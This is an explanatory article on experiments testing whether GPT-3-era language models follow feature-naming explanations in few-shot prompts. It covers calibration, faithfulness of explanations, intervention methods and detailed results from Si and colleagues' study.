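# Testing whether language models use the features that explanations in a prompt name

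## Background: few-shot prompts, features and faithful explanations

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words that might come next in a text. In-context learning means getting the model to do a task by putting solved examples or instructions in its input text, called the prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). These prompts often include explanations as well as answers. Some research examines whether a model follows the explanations in its prompt, while other research examines whether the explanations a model writes about its own answers are true. The two lines of research use many of the same terms, so their results are easy to confuse.

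### A prompt with three solved examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes few-shot prompting with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. It sorts prompts by the number of solved examples, or demonstrations, they contain. A zero-shot prompt has none, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt typically has 10 to 100. The usual alternative, fine-tuning, changes the weights and tends to need thousands of labelled examples. The paper's terms do not specify whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one from its training.

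A very small few-shot prompt for sorting reviews could look like this:

```
Input: A gripping film with a superb cast. Label: 1
Input: The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. Label: 0
Input: I laughed from the first scene to the last. Label: 1
Input: The best noodles I have eaten in years. Label:
```

The first three lines are demonstrations and the fourth is the test item. The model's prediction is whichever of "1" and "0" it assigns the higher probability as the next word. These digits are the label words, the strings that stand for the two classes. "Positive" and "negative" could also be label words, but they would give the model a hint about the task.

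A feature is a property of a text that a rule can determine, such as its sentiment, length or topic. We write a feature as a function h from texts to 0 or 1. Let h1(x) be 1 when review x is favourable, and let h2(x) be 1 when x is about a film. Both functions give the correct label for all three demonstrations, but for the noodles h1 gives 1 and h2 gives 0. The prompt doesn't show which function its author had in mind. Less sensible rules also fit the demonstrations, such as "label 0 if the text begins with 'The'" or "label 0 if it contains 'was'".

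Most people would probably guess sentiment, but finding out which feature a model uses requires testing. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) studied this in GPT-3, partly by adding to each demonstration a fixed sentence that names one of the competing features.

### Explanations before and after the label

A sentence of that sort can go in either of two places. Here is the first demonstration again, in both versions:

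```
A gripping film with a superb cast. The review is favourable. Therefore, the label is 1.
A gripping film with a superb cast. The label is 1, because the review is favourable.
```

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) calls the upper format explain-then-predict and the lower one predict-then-explain. A model given demonstrations in either format usually follows that format, so it also writes an explanation for the test item.

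The order matters because a language model produces text from left to right, and each new word depends only on the words before it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as formulas, with x for the input, z for the explanation and ŷ for the predicted label:

- explain-then-predict: z ~ p(z | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, z)
- predict-then-explain: ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), then z ~ p(z | x, ŷ)

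The sign "~" means "is drawn from this probability distribution", and anything to the right of the bar can influence the draw. In explain-then-predict, the explanation z is to the right of the bar when the model draws the label. In predict-then-explain, the model writes z after the label, so z is not to the right of the bar and cannot have affected the label.

In the few-shot case, all of these terms are conditioned on the demonstrations, which contain explanations in both formats. As Ye and Durrett point out, the prompt's explanations can therefore influence the label even when the model's own explanation comes too late to do so. Their results include a likely case of this. On a synthetic question-answering task, text-davinci-002 (a later version of GPT-3 with extra training on instructions) scored 72.0% with plain demonstrations, 81.1% with predict-then-explain and 86.9% with explain-then-predict.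 The nine-point gain from predict-then-explain has to come from the demonstrations. On their other two datasets, that format changed the model's accuracy by half a point or less.

Putting an explanation before the label does not always improve accuracy. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, explain-then-predict prompting lowered the accuracy of the older InstructGPT model from 56.8% to 41.8%.

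### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the model labels the noodle review "1" and adds "because the review is favourable". The review is favourable, and that makes sense of the label. But the explanation may still be wrong about why the model predicted "1", if it did so because the review doesn't contain the word "was".

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard treatment of this gap. They distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either without the other. In one of their examples, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst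 outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Two of their recommendations rule out natural-seeming ways to evaluate faithfulness. Human raters cannot score it, because they don't know how the model reached its answer, and if they did, they would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with correct, human-provided answers also fails, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should describe what went wrong and may look terrible. They also describe a thought experiment about usefulness, in which a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

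Accuracy about the text is another separate property. Ye and Durrett checked whether explanations agreed with the input passage and whether they supported the model's answer. On the synthetic task, 95.2% of InstructGPT's predict-then-explain explanations supported the answer, but only 51.6% agreed with the passage. These checks are useful, particularly because inaccurate explanations tended to accompany wrong answers. But an explanation could pass both and still be unfaithful, as the noodle example shows.

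Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Explanations simplify, so a critic can always find some input where an explanation departs from what the model did. They wanted measures of how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. Even this is hard to measure because, as Sun notes, nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. Sun and co-workers trained models to do better on one such test at a time and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other tests, so a claim that an explanation is faithful means little unless it names the test.

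Faithfulness applies most naturally to a self-explanation, which a model gives of its own prediction. When a person writes "The review is about a film. Therefore, the label is 1" in a prompt, they are stating the rule behind a demonstration, not describing the model's computation. A researcher can sensibly examine only whether the model follows that rule.

### Detecting, following and reporting a feature

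The noodle review raises three questions that are easy to run together.

- **Detection:** can the model tell that the review is about a restaurant?
- **Following:** if the demonstrations carry explanations that name the topic, does the model label the review by its topic and answer "0"?
- **Reporting:** when the model explains its answer, does it name the feature that in fact drove the answer?

Detection is the easiest to test. A researcher can ask the model what the review is about, or train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers the network computes while producing an output) as input. A model that cannot detect the topic cannot follow it either, so a failure to follow is hard to interpret without a detection test.

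Detecting a feature in a model's activations is only weak evidence that the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer wrongly. They split its activations into thousands of components and picked out the ones that a probe for truth weighted most heavily. The model's answer was also sensitive to some of these. Removing this shared group flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the size of the group. Removing an equal number of components that the probe weighted heavily but the answer was not sensitive to flipped about 6%, compared with 1% for components chosen at random. Much of what the probe could detect therefore had little to do with the model's answers.

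Models can also predict a rule's labels better than they can state the rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four models 100 or 200 demonstrations of a hidden rule over seven or eight attributes, then had them both label new cases and state the rule. The direct labels were right 67% to 83% of the time. When the researchers applied the models' stated rules to the same cases, accuracy fell to between 50% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The stated rules named nearly every attribute as relevant. The models' labels therefore did not come from the rules they wrote down. This is weaker than a finding of unfaithful self-explanation, because the researchers asked for the rule behind the demonstrations and not for the reason behind a particular answer.

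### Four places to intervene

To learn what a prediction depends on, researchers change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and compare the outputs. In the kind of experiment discussed here, they can intervene in this way at four places.

| Place | Change for the noodle review | What a different label would show |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's explanations | Name topic instead of sentiment in every demonstration | The label depends on the explanations in the prompt |
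| The input text | Replace "best" with "worst" | The label depends on sentiment, or at least on that word |
| The model's written explanation | Delete or replace the sentence that the model wrote before its label | The label depends on the words of that sentence |
| The internal activations | Insert activations from a run on "The worst noodles I have eaten in years" | The label depends on information in those activations |

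Changing a prompt can help show whether a model follows it. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) give a clean example in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, although their task involved numbers rather than reviews. They asked models to predict the next number after a few examples, and added a sentence about the source of the numbers, such as that the underlying mean came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. They measured the sentence's value as the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the error by as much. When the stated standard deviation was 10, the sentence was worth about 35 demonstrations to an ideal statistical predictor, and GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B matched this when they could reason before answering. When the sentence gave the same means but a standard deviation of 30, its value to those three models fell to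 between 11 and 14 demonstrations. Since nothing else had changed, the models must have been using the stated figure. With reasoning switched off, no model got a third of the ideal value from the sentence with the standard deviation of 10, so a model's tendency to follow its prompt can vary a great deal with how it is run.

Changing the input text can test whether a model's explanation is faithful. If the model's explanation for the label "1" is that the review is favourable, replacing "best" with "worst" should change the label. If the label stays at "1", that is evidence against the explanation.

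In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made both kinds of edit to the model's own written explanation, using five small models and four tasks with two possible answers. They first replaced the reasoning before correct answers with an ellipsis. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the models had mostly settled on an answer before writing any reasoning. More answers changed when the researchers substituted reasoning that argued for the wrong answer. On a task about spotting anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its answers. An explanation before the label can therefore change an answer that the model would have given without any explanation.

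The best-known method for activations is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates with two short prompts. One run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" yields "Paris", and another on "The Colosseum is in" yields "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and word position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the inserted activation carried enough information to shift the answer.

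Cox and colleagues used a related method, steering, in which they pushed activations towards "yes" or "no" while the model wrote its reasoning. One steered model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This is a rare case in which the experimenters knew what had changed the answer, because they had changed it themselves, and the written explanation did not mention the steering.

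Any of these edits can disturb more than its target. If an edit reduces a model to random guessing on a two-way task, about half of the model's answers will flip, regardless of what the edit targeted. Cox and colleagues therefore also shifted the activations by the same amount in unrelated directions. They counted the flips from steering as meaningful only because these shifts caused fewer.

### Why correct answers are not enough

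A model can label new reviews correctly without having found the right feature. Suppose that all the new reviews resemble the demonstrations, with praise for films and complaints about restaurants. A model that goes by sentiment and a model that goes by topic will both score 100%. Adding a thousand more such reviews would not distinguish the two models, because both rules give the same label to every review.

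The same thing happens outside toy examples. *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers and robots, includes runs in which the researchers withheld the rule the agent was supposed to apply. A few of these runs succeeded anyway. In one, the agent opened the first safe Minesweeper cell in reading order, which happened to match the rule on all three boards. Liu and colleagues guarded against a related problem by checking that only one rule in their set fitted each batch of demonstrations. Otherwise, a model that stated the "wrong" rule might have picked another that fitted equally well.

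The noodle review is more informative because sentiment and topic give it different labels. An answer of "1" counts against topic, and an answer of "0" counts against sentiment. Even so, "0" would not establish that the model used topic, because the review also begins with "The", and the model could have used that or another feature that nobody thought to compare.

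## How the templated-explanation experiment works

Si and colleagues built a test set of texts like the noodle review, in which two features imply different labels. For the demonstrations in the prompt, they used texts in which both features imply the same label. They then added a sentence naming one of the features to every demonstration and measured whether the model labelled more of the test texts according to that feature.

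### Demonstrations that fit two rules

Each experiment compares a pair of features. The default feature, h1, is the one that the dataset's own labels record, such as sentiment. The alternative feature, h2, is a competitor, such as length. Both give every text a 0 or a 1, so a pair of features divides the texts into four groups. These are the groups for sentiment and length, where h2 is 1 for a review shorter than 40 words:

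| Review | h1 (sentiment) | h2 (length) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable and short | 1 | 1 | Demonstration with label 1 |
| Unfavourable and long | 0 | 0 | Demonstration with label 0 |
| Favourable and long | 1 | 0 | Test item |
| Unfavourable and short | 0 | 1 | Test item |

The demonstrations come in equal numbers from the two groups on which the features agree. Every demonstration x with label y satisfies y = h1(x) = h2(x), so the labels fit both features equally well. The test items come in equal numbers from the two groups on which the features disagree. The prompt doesn't determine a correct label for these items, so a researcher can only check which feature the model's label agrees with.

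Let f(x) be the label that the model gives to text x after the demonstrations. For either feature h, the h-accuracy is the share of test items on which f agrees with h:

```
h-accuracy = (1 / |D_test|) × Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)]
```

D_test is the set of test items, |D_test| is its size, and the sum runs over all the items. The term 1[...] equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 when it is false. If a model's label agrees with sentiment on 900 of 1,200 test items, its h1-accuracy is 75%.

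Its h2-accuracy must then be 25%, because the two accuracies always sum to 100%. On any test item, one feature is 0 and the other is 1, so the model's label, which is also 0 or 1, matches exactly one of them.

This only works with two labels. Si and colleagues suggest extending the method to three, for example with entailment, contradiction and neutrality as the values of one feature and fiction, government and telephone as the values of the other. A model could then choose a label that matches neither feature, and the sum could fall below 1.

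The difference between the two accuracies measures the feature bias. When both are 50%, the model has no overall preference, but very different models could get this score. A model could answer at random, or it could answer "1" every time, which agrees with sentiment on all the favourable long reviews and with length on all the unfavourable short ones. A model that uses a third feature would also score about 50% if that feature were unrelated to sentiment and length.

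### Four tasks and their features

Si and colleagues took their texts from public datasets for four tasks:

| Task | Dataset | Default feature (h1) | Alternative features (h2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | IMDb film reviews and Yelp reviews | Favourable or unfavourable | Domain (IMDb or Yelp); length; final punctuation mark; presence of the word "food" or "nice"; presence of a word in capitals |
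| Toxicity classification | CivilComments | Toxic or not | Gender, sexuality, religion or race mentioned; length; presence of a word in capitals |
| Natural language inference | MultiNLI | Whether the first sentence entails the second | Domain (government or fiction, government or telephone); lexical overlap; length of the second sentence relative to the first; negation in the second sentence |
| Question answering | BoolQ | Whether the answer is yes or no | Question word; lexical overlap; presence of "same as" in the question; passage length |

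The lexical overlap feature is 1 in the inference task when the first sentence contains all the words of the second, and in question answering when the passage contains all the words of the question. MultiNLI originally had three labels, so Si and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment".

The researchers read the alternative features from the datasets' metadata or computed them with simple rules. A model could plausibly use many of these features, because earlier research had found that they correlate with the labels in such datasets. For example, a model can often guess that one sentence entails another from the words they share, without working out what either sentence means.

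Anyone rerunning the experiment has to be careful about which value counts as 1. In the appendix, 1 means short for reviews but long for passages, and an example in the main text reverses the digits for length. Si and colleagues also list a comparison between mentions of Asian and white people, but give no template for it.

### The baseline run

The baseline has no explanations. For one pair of features, the procedure is:

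1. Draw eight texts with h1 = h2 = 1 and eight with h1 = h2 = 0, and shuffle them.
2. Write each one as "Input:", the text, "Label:" and its digit. Add the test item in the same format, but without a digit.
3. Find the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "0" as the next word, calibrate them, and take the label with the higher score.
4. Do this for 1,200 test items, half from each group, and compute the h-accuracies.
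5. Repeat with two more random sets of demonstrations and average the results.

Calibration is necessary because language models are biased towards certain labels whatever the input is. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) traced this in GPT-3 to biases towards labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data. When the prompt contained three positive demonstrations followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. Si and colleagues balanced the labels to remove the frequency bias, and shuffled the demonstrations so that the bias towards later labels would not always favour the same one. Calibration should reduce any bias that remains.

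In this experiment, a preference for one label mostly hides a feature bias. Suppose a model classifies reviews by sentiment but also strongly favours the answer "1". It will answer "1" on many unfavourable short reviews, and these answers count as matching the length label. The accuracies for sentiment and length both move towards 50%, so the model's preference for sentiment seems weaker than it is.

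To calibrate, Zhao and colleagues replaced the test item with a string that should carry no information, such as "N/A". After one pair of demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%. They then divided each label's probability for the real test item by its probability for "N/A". A review with probabilities of 55% for positive and 45% for negative would score 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18, so its calibrated label would be negative. In practice, they averaged the probabilities for three such inputs: "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string.

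Calibration is less reliable for pairs of texts, which two of the four tasks use. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a case in which the question and the answer are both "N/A". Because they match, the model leans towards "entailment", and dividing by its probabilities for this input introduces a new bias. The problem could be worse when the alternative feature is lexical overlap, because two copies of "N/A" overlap completely. A careful rerun would report results for these tasks with and without calibration.

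The choice of demonstrations can also have a large effect. Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the same four demonstrations could change the small model's accuracy on a sentiment dataset from 54.3% to 93.4%, and accuracy still varied a lot between prompts with 16 demonstrations. The random choice of 1,200 test items adds an error of at most about three percentage points either way to the h-accuracy for a given prompt. Three sets of demonstrations give a much rougher estimate of how the result varies between prompts.

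Si and colleagues ran all their experiments in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3, the original davinci and text-davinci-002, because smaller models often did no better than chance on tasks such as inference. The two versions differ in pretraining data as well as in instruction tuning (further training on following instructions), so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning. Si and colleagues describe text-davinci-002 as a model trained with human feedback, but *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* reports, citing OpenAI's index of models, that OpenAI did not train it with the reinforcement learning from human feedback that the InstructGPT paper describes.

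OpenAI shut down both models on 4 January 2024 and scheduled their recommended replacements, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, for shutdown on 28 September 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Rerunning the experiment therefore requires another model, preferably one with public weights, because calibration needs the probabilities of both labels.

### A prompt with and without the template

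Here is a baseline prompt for sentiment against length. It has four demonstrations where Si and colleagues used sixteen, but is otherwise complete:

```
Input: A gripping film with a superb cast. Label: 1
Input: We waited an hour for a table and another forty minutes for the food, which arrived cold. The waiter argued with us about the bill, the chairs were sticky, and the manager laughed when we complained. None of us will be going back. Label: 0
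Input: The plot makes no sense, the jokes fall flat, and the two leads look as if they met on the morning of the shoot. I checked my watch six times in the first hour and left before the end, which I have never done before. Label: 0
Input: Wonderful noodles and friendly staff. Label: 1
Input: Dull from start to finish. Label:
```

Both favourable reviews have fewer than 40 words, and both unfavourable ones have more. Each label is used for one film review and one restaurant review, so topic doesn't predict the label. The test review is unfavourable and short, so labelling it by sentiment gives "0" and labelling it by length gives "1".

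The explanation condition adds a fixed sentence to each demonstration, between the text and the digit. To steer the model towards length, the prompt becomes this (with the two long reviews cut short for display):

```
Input: A gripping film with a superb cast. Label: The review is shorter than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 1
Input: We waited an hour for a table [...] Label: The review is longer than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 0
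Input: The plot makes no sense [...] Label: The review is longer than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 0
Input: Wonderful noodles and friendly staff. Label: The review is shorter than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 1
Input: Dull from start to finish. Label:
```

To steer the model towards sentiment instead, the texts and digits would stay the same, but the first explanation would be "The review has a positive sentiment. Therefore, the answer is 1", and the others would change in the same way. Since the demonstrations fit both features, both sets of explanations are true of all of them.

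Si and colleagues wrote two such sentences for each feature, one for each value. For the domain feature, the label 1 sentence is "The review is from IMDB movie reviews. Therefore, the answer is 1." For the negation feature in the inference task, the label 1 sentence is "The second sentence contains negation words. Therefore, the answer is 1."

The experiment uses templates because explanations written by hand for each text are hard to obtain. Handwritten explanations could also give the model information about the text beyond its sentiment. For example, a person explaining why the first review is favourable might mention the cast. The template gives only the feature and its value.

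### The model writes its own explanation for the test item

The second prompt also ends at "Label:". It includes no explanation for the test item, because the demonstrations lead the model to write one before it gives the label. This is Ye and Durrett's explain-then-predict format, except that it uses fixed sentences instead of explanations that differ from one demonstration to the next. Si and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, to 0, so the model wrote the most probable word at each step.

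Given the review "Dull from start to finish.", a model that follows the demonstrations starts with "The review is" and then has to choose between "shorter" and "longer", which requires it to judge the review's length. It then completes the sentence and writes a digit, which can depend on both the sentence and the review.

The h-accuracy depends only on the digit. Suppose the model misjudges the length and writes "The review is longer than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 0". This counts towards sentiment, even though the model wrote about length and gave the digit that matches its sentence. A rerun should save the sentences and count how often they are correct, which requires no extra model runs.

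Si and colleagues do not specify how they handled calibration in this condition, where it is difficult. "N/A" is shorter than 40 words, so a model that follows the template would presumably write that and answer "1". The probability of "1" would then reflect the length of "N/A" as well as any bias towards "1", and dividing by it would penalise "1" for more than that bias. The simplest alternative is to use the digit the model writes, without calibration. But if only the baseline is calibrated, part of any difference between the two conditions could come from the calibration, so it would be safer to report an uncalibrated baseline as well.

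### What the other conditions control for

The baseline measures a model's feature bias before any intervention. Without this baseline, a high h2-accuracy after the explanations could mean that the model already preferred h2. Si and colleagues therefore measured the effect of an intervention as the increase in h-accuracy for the intended feature over the baseline. If the h2-accuracy rose from 20% to 50%, the effect would be 30 percentage points.

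Besides the explanations, they tried three other interventions, each of them separately. These are the changes that each would make to the length prompt:

| Condition | Change to the baseline prompt |
|---|---|
| Meaningful label words | "Length? short" replaces "1", and "Length? long" replaces "0" |
| Instruction | A passage at the start describes the task as judging length and defines the two digits |
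| Disambiguating demonstrations | Half of the demonstrations become favourable long reviews with label 0 or unfavourable short reviews with label 1 |

The researchers steered the models towards h1 in some runs and towards h2 in others. They left sentiment analysis out of the averages for steering towards h1 because the models' preference for sentiment was already so strong that it had little room to increase.

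Meaningful label words indicate the feature without a sentence of explanation. If they worked as well as the templates, a researcher would have little reason to think that explaining the label mattered more than naming the feature. The words for sentiment are "positive" and "negative". Most other features also get a short question, and sometimes only the question indicates the feature, as in "Uppercase words? yes", where "yes" could be a label for almost any task. New label words can also introduce new biases. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted the label "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a dataset with equal numbers of each, so calibration is particularly important here.

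An instruction names the feature once, before all the demonstrations, and the model still answers with only a digit. Comparing instructions with templated explanations therefore helps separate the effect of telling the model which feature to use from that of having it write the feature's value first. The comparison is imperfect because the wording also differs. The length instruction asks whether the review is longer than 40 words, then continues 'Please answer with "1" for shorter than 40 words and "0" for longer'. A model that treats "1" as "yes" would give the wrong digit.

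The disambiguating demonstrations provide evidence for a feature without naming it. When the intended feature is length, length predicts the correct label in all sixteen demonstrations and sentiment in only eight, so the demonstrations rule out sentiment. This condition measures how much examples alone affect the model and provides a baseline for judging the explanations. If the explanations have a larger effect, a sentence about the feature influences the model more than the eight examples that rule out sentiment. If neither has an effect, the model may be unable to detect the feature.

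More recent experiments have used similar mixtures of examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared demonstrations that fit several rules with demonstrations that pointed to a single rule, keeping the number of demonstrations, the prompt format and the test questions the same. It tested two tasks, one of which was to name the sport associated with a country. On both tasks, the model was more accurate with demonstrations that pointed to a single rule, and the gap generally grew with more demonstrations.

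*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the model's current computation. Its prompts had two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one, and attention shifted towards the unambiguous ones. Position also strongly influences attention, and recent examples tend to get more of it, so the experimenters ran each mixture in two arrangements, with the two kinds of example in different places. Si and colleagues relied on random shuffling. With only three sets of demonstrations, the disambiguating ones could by chance have fallen mostly near the end or the start of the prompt.

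## What the experiment found, feature by feature

Both GPT-3 models strongly preferred sentiment to most of the competing features, but the two models' preferences differed on other tasks. Templated explanations could shift these preferences a lot, especially in text-davinci-002. Si and colleagues published the results in 2023, and OpenAI has since shut down both models, so the numbers below may not hold for current systems.

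### Preferences before any intervention

In the baseline, the prompt contained only texts and digits. This table gives the average h1-accuracy for each task. A score below 50% means the model leaned towards the alternative feature.

| Task | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Toxicity classification | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Natural language inference | 31.9% | 66.1% |
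| Question answering | 38.2% | 73.4% |

On reviews, text-davinci-002 labelled at least 97% of the test items by sentiment when the rival feature was punctuation, length, capitals or a particular word, and 92.4% when it was domain (IMDb or Yelp). The original davinci was similar except on domain, where it labelled 56.1% of items by sentiment and 43.9% by domain. Its label for the noodle review, which is favourable but not about a film, would therefore have been hard to predict.

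On pairs of texts, davinci leaned towards the alternative features on average. In question answering, it followed each of the four alternatives on 59% to 66% of items. The rates varied more in the inference task, where it followed domain on 88.5% of items, word overlap on 69.5%, relative length on 52.3% and negation on 41.9%. text-davinci-002 favoured the dataset's label over every alternative in both tasks. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed it to similar tasks, though the two models also differ in pretraining data.

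Some of davinci's apparent preferences may arise because it can't detect the default feature. When half of the demonstrations ruled out the alternative, davinci still labelled only 53.2% of the inference items by entailment, which is barely better than guessing.

The same problem affects the toxicity results. Neither model showed much preference between toxicity and the groups a comment mentioned, although davinci followed length (63.4%) and capitals (67.6%) more often than toxicity. For text-davinci-002, this may reflect difficulty reproducing the dataset's toxicity labels rather than a lack of preference. No intervention got it to follow toxicity on more than 66.8% of items for any pair of features, while explanations got it to follow religion on 94.3%. Si and colleagues also warn against generalising from these results about how strongly models are biased towards protected social attributes.

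### Average effects of the interventions

This table gives the average change from the baseline, in percentage points:

| Intervention | davinci, towards h1 | davinci, towards h2 | text-davinci-002, towards h1 | text-davinci-002, towards h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 39.5% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 30.5% |
| Templated explanations | +14.4 | +14.3 | +6.9 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating demonstrations | +12.9 | +18.6 | +9.4 | +21.1 |
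| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +15.6 | +7.1 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +24.2 |

Two of these averages don't match the detailed results in the paper's appendix. Averaging the appendix figures gives +11.3 instead of +6.9 for explanations towards h1 in text-davinci-002, and +12.7 instead of +15.6 for label words towards h2 in davinci. The other averages agree to within a point.

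Explanations had the largest effect on text-davinci-002 when the researchers steered it towards the alternative features. A fixed sentence naming the feature raised the model's average h2-accuracy from 30.5% to 64.3%, while eight demonstrations that ruled out the default feature raised it to 51.6%. In davinci, the demonstrations did slightly better than the explanations.

The instruction had almost no effect on davinci, even though it names the same feature as the explanations. The explanations may have worked better because they also repeat the feature's name in every demonstration and lead the model to write a value for the test item before its digit.

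### Results for each alternative feature

This table shows the h2-accuracy of text-davinci-002 when the researchers steered it towards the alternative feature, in per cent:

| Task and feature | Baseline | Explanations | Disambiguating demonstrations | Label words | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment analysis** | | | | | |
| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 49.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 14.6 |
| Domain | 7.6 | 73.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
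| Length | 1.4 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 72.3 | 18.9 |
| "Food" or "nice" | 2.2 | 32.6 | 34.3 | 12.4 | 31.4 |
| Capitals | 1.6 | 44.0 | 43.8 | 12.8 | 38.3 |
| **Toxicity classification** | | | | | |
| Gender or sexuality | 54.1 | 87.9 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 77.1 |
| Race | 49.1 | 92.6 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| Religion | 58.0 | 94.3 | 78.2 | 92.3 | 90.6 |
| Length | 54.1 | 96.4 | 69.0 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| Capitals | 51.2 | 52.0 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 56.3 |
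| **Natural language inference** | | | | | |
| Domain | 34.1 | 83.9 | 75.7 | 96.6 | 75.8 |
| Relative length | 27.3 | 53.8 | 40.1 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
| Negation | 34.7 | 43.8 | 35.4 | 33.8 | 63.4 |
| Word overlap | 39.2 | 42.3 | 51.9 | 36.1 | 35.4 |
| **Question answering** | | | | | |
| Question word | 20.3 | 60.6 | 31.1 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Word overlap | 28.7 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 21.5 | 30.7 |
| "Same as" | 32.0 | 66.1 | 38.0 | 37.5 | 51.1 |
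| Passage length | 25.4 | 50.1 | 37.9 | 64.0 | 48.5 |

Two entries above correct apparent misprints in the paper, which gives 15.6 for punctuation with an instruction and 22.4 for "food" or "nice" with label words. With those figures, the h1- and h2-accuracies sum to more than 100%. With the corrected values, they sum to 100% and agree with the paper's averages for the task.

Explanations raised the h2-accuracy in every row, but the gains ranged from 1 to 66 points. The contrast with the disambiguating demonstrations is sharpest for punctuation. Eight demonstrations in which punctuation, but not sentiment, predicted the label raised the h2-accuracy by about one point, while the explanations raised it by almost 49, to 49.5%. That score doesn't show that the model had learned to label by punctuation, because guessing would do about as well.

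The pattern is reversed for domain, where explanations raised the h2-accuracy from 7.6% to 73.6%, but each of the other three interventions raised it to about 99%. So text-davinci-002 could clearly tell IMDb reviews from Yelp reviews, and something about the explanation format limited its accuracy. The model may have written the wrong source, or written the right one and then given a digit that matched the sentiment. The published accuracies are based only on the digits, so they don't show which happened.

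Length allows the best comparison between tasks because the explanations for reviews and comments use the same 40-word threshold and nearly the same words. With explanations, text-davinci-002 labelled 96.4% of comments by length but only 57.4% of reviews, so an inability to judge length probably doesn't fully explain the low score on reviews. A natural explanation is that the model has a stronger tendency to label by sentiment, although the reviews may also have been harder to judge because their lengths were closer to the threshold.

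For word overlap, h2-accuracy in the inference task rose only from 39.2% to 42.3%, and no intervention raised it above 51.9%. Si and colleagues suspect that models find this feature hard to recognise. That is plausible, since the model has to check every word of one sentence against another, but they did not separately test whether models can detect overlap. In davinci, explanations that named overlap lowered h2-accuracy from 69.5% to 50.0% in the inference task and from 58.9% to 50.1% in question answering. Davinci may have written the same sentence and digit for nearly every item.

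Davinci was easier to steer than text-davinci-002 on the question-word feature but harder on the review features overall. Explanations that named the question word raised davinci's h2-accuracy from 60.2% to 98.3%, while text-davinci-002 rose from a much lower baseline to only 60.6%. Across the review features, explanations raised davinci's average from 10.7% to 37.4% and text-davinci-002's from 2.7% to 48.3%.

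Two rows are less reliable because of how the prompts were worded. For capitals in comments, the appendix lists the same sentence for labels 1 and 0, saying that the comment contains a word in capitals. If the prompts used this sentence for both labels, the explanations couldn't have helped the model distinguish them, which would fit the rise of less than a point. For negation, the instruction assigns 1 to sentences without negation words, while the template assigns 1 to sentences with them. Unless the researchers also reversed the labels, either the instruction or the template contradicted the demonstrations.

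### Conclusions and limits of the GPT-3 study

Si and colleagues concluded that interventions work best when a model has only a weak preference or already prefers the intended feature. The final rates for text-davinci-002 fit that conclusion. With explanations, it followed the alternative feature on 86.5% of toxicity items, where it had started out nearly neutral, but on only 48.3% of sentiment items. However, the rate rose more for sentiment (45.6 points) than for toxicity (32.4 points). The sentiment baseline was near zero, which left more room for a rise, so the ranking could differ on a scale other than percentage points, such as log-odds.

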